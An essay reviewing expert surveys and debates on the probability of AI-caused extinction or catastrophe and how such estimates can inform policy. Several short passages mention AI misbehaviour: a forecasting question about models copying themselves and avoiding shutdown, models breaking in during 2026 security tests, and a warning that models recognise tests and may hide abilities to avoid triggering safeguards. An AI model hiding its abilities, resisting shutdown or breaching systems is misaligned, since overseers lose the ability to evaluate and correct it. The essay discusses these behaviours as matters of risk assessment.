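Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. All of them had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Nearly all answered one of three questions about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

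| What would cause the disaster | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

The answers aren't quite consistent. Researchers asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the second category includes the first. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the graduates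 had seen the odds of other rare events.

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. If such people were also more willing to respond, the survey exaggerates how worried the field was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of this problem. Its Harvard audience gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to almost the same question, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are hardly typical.

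Estimates also depend on how bad a disaster has to be to count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks on a single scale. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new precautions. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

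If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the outcomes are probably correlated and the survey didn't ask about the combined chance. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and specialists may overrate what they study. But their ratings don't separate present harms from catastrophic ones as sharply as people do in the public debate. The experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with cost-effective precautions, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

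The numbers are much lower for larger disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
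| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 70%. Superforecasters have often been more skeptical than AI experts about extinction, so their higher figure here suggests that people can reject the most extreme forecasts and still see a strong case for preparing for serious accidents.

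### What they disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and used language models to break each opinion about AI into a chain of premises, which could concern current facts, future events, causes, definitions or values. They then had the models compare optimistic and pessimistic chains on the same subject and pick out premises that contradicted each other.

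The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep pace, and he thinks many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster.

Koçak and colleagues counted the basic disagreements, leaving out those that would disappear if people settled another one. The table omits disagreements over definitions, which were rare:

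| Subject of the disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Evidence can resolve some of the disagreements that complicate risk assessment. Experiments can test claims about causes, and time will settle many forecasts. More evidence is less helpful in settling conflicts of values, such as whether an AI companion could ever count as a real friend.

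People can accept similar facts about AI and still disagree about extinction. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, for example, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls AI's recent results in mathematics impressive but doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. He argues that existing systems improve particular parts of themselves under human direction, and compares this to chemists who can make some components of a living cell but can't assemble one that works. The comparison is suggestive, but engineers can already copy and edit an entire AI system, while chemists have no artificial cell to start from.

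Koçak and colleagues' result is limited because they studied the guests of one podcast and used language models to infer the premises about values that speakers left unstated, about 43% of the total, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains they checked. More importantly, the study compares people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Values may matter much more in a dispute between AI safety researchers and someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely but believes that the worst-off people should come first.

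Differences in how well experts know the arguments may also explain some of the gap. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas could make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn them.

Long discussion between skeptics and worried experts left most of their disagreement in place, which suggests that ignorance isn't its main cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in the spring of 2023 that brought together eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. They read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried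 expert 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussions.

The worried and skeptical groups could each summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused their disagreement. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what has happened to other large mammals since humans arrived.

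With only 22 participants, the exercise can't show how typical these views are. The institute also recruited people who disagreed strongly, which partly explains the size of the gap. The lack of change in participants' views is more informative, and suggests that a government that waits for experts to agree may wait a very long time.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact without having seen one, because they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size. Nobody has a comparable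 theory of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good record might still give people a reason to trust someone's judgment. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary records can't reveal who is good at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters:

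1. One always gives the true probability.
2. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every very small risk.
3. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of giving the accurate forecaster the better score. The numbers are this large partly because the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. The objection still holds, because that is far more than anyone could collect about AI.

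Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a guess about future AI is a weak one. For instance, it would be hard to justify a ban on openly released AI models to the companies and researchers who benefit from them.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which different readers understand differently. She also defends estimates that change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting in geopolitics, but it is a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting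 works there. Troop movements gave the Metaculus users new evidence every week, and they soon found out whether they were right.

Another of Hickman's examples accidentally shows both the danger and the value of numerical estimates. She imagines a skeptic who gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance and a major AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance. If the attack happened, the skeptic would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in 1,000. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the estimate to one in 1,000 implies a chance of catastrophe of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times what the skeptic claims. People evidently find such small probabilities hard to handle, but nobody could have found the mistake if the skeptic had only said "very unlikely".

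In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of the podcast Doom Debates replies more bluntly that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can give one for an event that has never happened. Such an estimate is meaningful but not necessarily accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt its accuracy.

Forecasts about AI have gone badly wrong even on questions with far more evidence than extinction. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to need 27 years before it could solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI announced its solution to one of the seven,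 the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. These errors support Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of forecasts, but not their suspicion that forecasters exaggerate the danger, because the experts underestimated AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can show the chance of extinction to be 5% rather than 1%, so a law that makes sense only at 5% is poorly justified. But doing nothing also relies on an estimate, that the danger is small enough to ignore, which is no easier to justify. It is sensible for governments to look for measures that can be justified without a precise figure.

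### Ranges and dated questions

One approach is to ask for a range of probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap comes from the three sides you haven't seen. A single probability, such as 1/3, would hide how much you don't know.

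For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against. Probability is the evidence for divided by all the evidence, for and against. Lohn invents figures that would produce the two groups' initial estimates in the 2023 exercise:

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
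|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, the groups agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree about how much reassuring evidence exists, so an assessor would know to examine that first. But nobody asked the real participants these questions, and their different views of history suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

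An honest range may be too wide to use. A range from 0.05% to 99.85% settles a decision only if the break-even probability lies outside it. Combining experts' estimates also requires choosing a method. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32% if the remainder of each estimate represents ignorance, but one of the standard rules makes it 3% if the remainder represents evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn admits that his method, like probability, is an attempt to "quantify the unknowable".

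Forecasters can also agree on questions that have a deadline and whose answers should change minds. In the 2023 exercise, one of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the skeptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if evaluators found no such abilities by then, because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing.

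Yet the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Small effects are logical because a skeptic who thought an alarming result was likely, and would be convinced by it, should already be more worried. The worried experts most wanted evidence about progress in alignment, while the skeptics wanted evidence about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. The break-ins during the security tests of 2026 come closer to what the skeptics asked for, though the models sought no lasting power.

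Questions that are easy to settle may do even less to change people's minds about extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. That forecast can soon be checked. But the participants in 2023 found that progress in many AI abilities, though interesting, did little to change their views on extinction. Such questions are more useful for identifying whose forecasts of AI progress deserve attention.

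### Thresholds and shared measures

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a particular danger appears. Developers already work this way when they set ability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. Skeptics who expect no model to reach a threshold can easily accept such a rule, because they expect it never to take effect. People who are worried get a promise of action if a model does reach it.

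Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable and that governments would soon restrict a release. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action less likely. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but both had already been released.

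A threshold is only as reliable as the test behind it. Coxon warns that models recognize tests, which is a serious problem because a model that hides an ability would never trigger the safeguard. Someone also has to set the threshold, and a company can raise it when a profitable model gets close. Thresholds suit harms that depend on new abilities, but a biased hiring tool can do damage with very old technology, so a government that acted only on thresholds would neglect it.

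The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest seeking an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as two candidates from Stix and Maas's work. Someone worried about present harms might support a military ban because AI already helps to kill people, while someone worried about extinction might support it to keep AI away from weapons it could use against everyone.

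Grace and colleagues' survey provides some evidence that such agreements are possible. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Some saw a definition of safety research that included work on bias and others saw one that didn't mention it, but their answers did not differ significantly. So researchers who disagreed widely about extinction mostly favored more safety research, whether or not the definition included a present harm.

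Agreement on a policy between experts who disagree about extinction is fragile because it can hide a dispute about what the policy should require. The two camps may both support "audits" until an agency has to write the instructions. If there is only enough money for either bias audits or weapons tests, they will argue again about which risks should come first. Agreement works best when one rule serves the same purpose for both camps, as a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would. It also requires people to cooperate with opponents whose motives they may distrust.

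### Is choosing the risks already political?

Some critics refuse that cooperation. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms and accuses them of "ridiculous distraction tactics". Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and link the concern with extinction to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Critics who hold such views are unlikely to fill in a risk matrix with the other side, and they can't easily take part in the open but constructive disagreement that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging.

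They have a serious argument for refusing. An assessment starts with a list of risks, and whoever writes the list decides whose problems deserve an answer. Including runaway superintelligence may support the idea that companies will and should build such a machine. On this view, even arguing that the probability is low concedes too much, because the critic has agreed to debate the companies' picture of the future.

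The scale of harm also involves political choices. Saeri and colleagues' scale put a million deaths and $100 billion in losses at the same level, although many people would consider the deaths far worse. None of its ten areas of harm directly covered harm to AI systems, so the experts struggled to rate risks to AI welfare, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main comparison. Leaving them out may have been reasonable, but different categories would have produced a different list of priorities.

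Sætra and Danaher answer that judging a risk and judging the politics of discussing it are separate tasks. An AI system's ability to help someone start a pandemic doesn't depend on who raises the question or what they hope to gain. Whether a government should spend its time on that question, and who benefits if it does, are political matters that should be debated separately. A critic can take part in both discussions, for example by arguing in the assessment that others have overestimated the chance of extinction, and in the political debate that companies have too much influence over the agenda. The participants might find that regulators have enough time for both present and catastrophic harms.

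The distinction is sound for probabilities but harder to maintain for severity, because weighing lost jobs against deaths requires a moral judgment, and experts have no special authority to make it for everyone else. Assessors can address this by publishing their list of harms and their severity scale before they start, and by letting the people at risk challenge both. This won't satisfy someone who thinks any discussion of extinction serves AI companies, but critics could contest the political choices without having to dispute every estimate. Forecasters could also defend their estimates without being expected to defend the companies that quote them.
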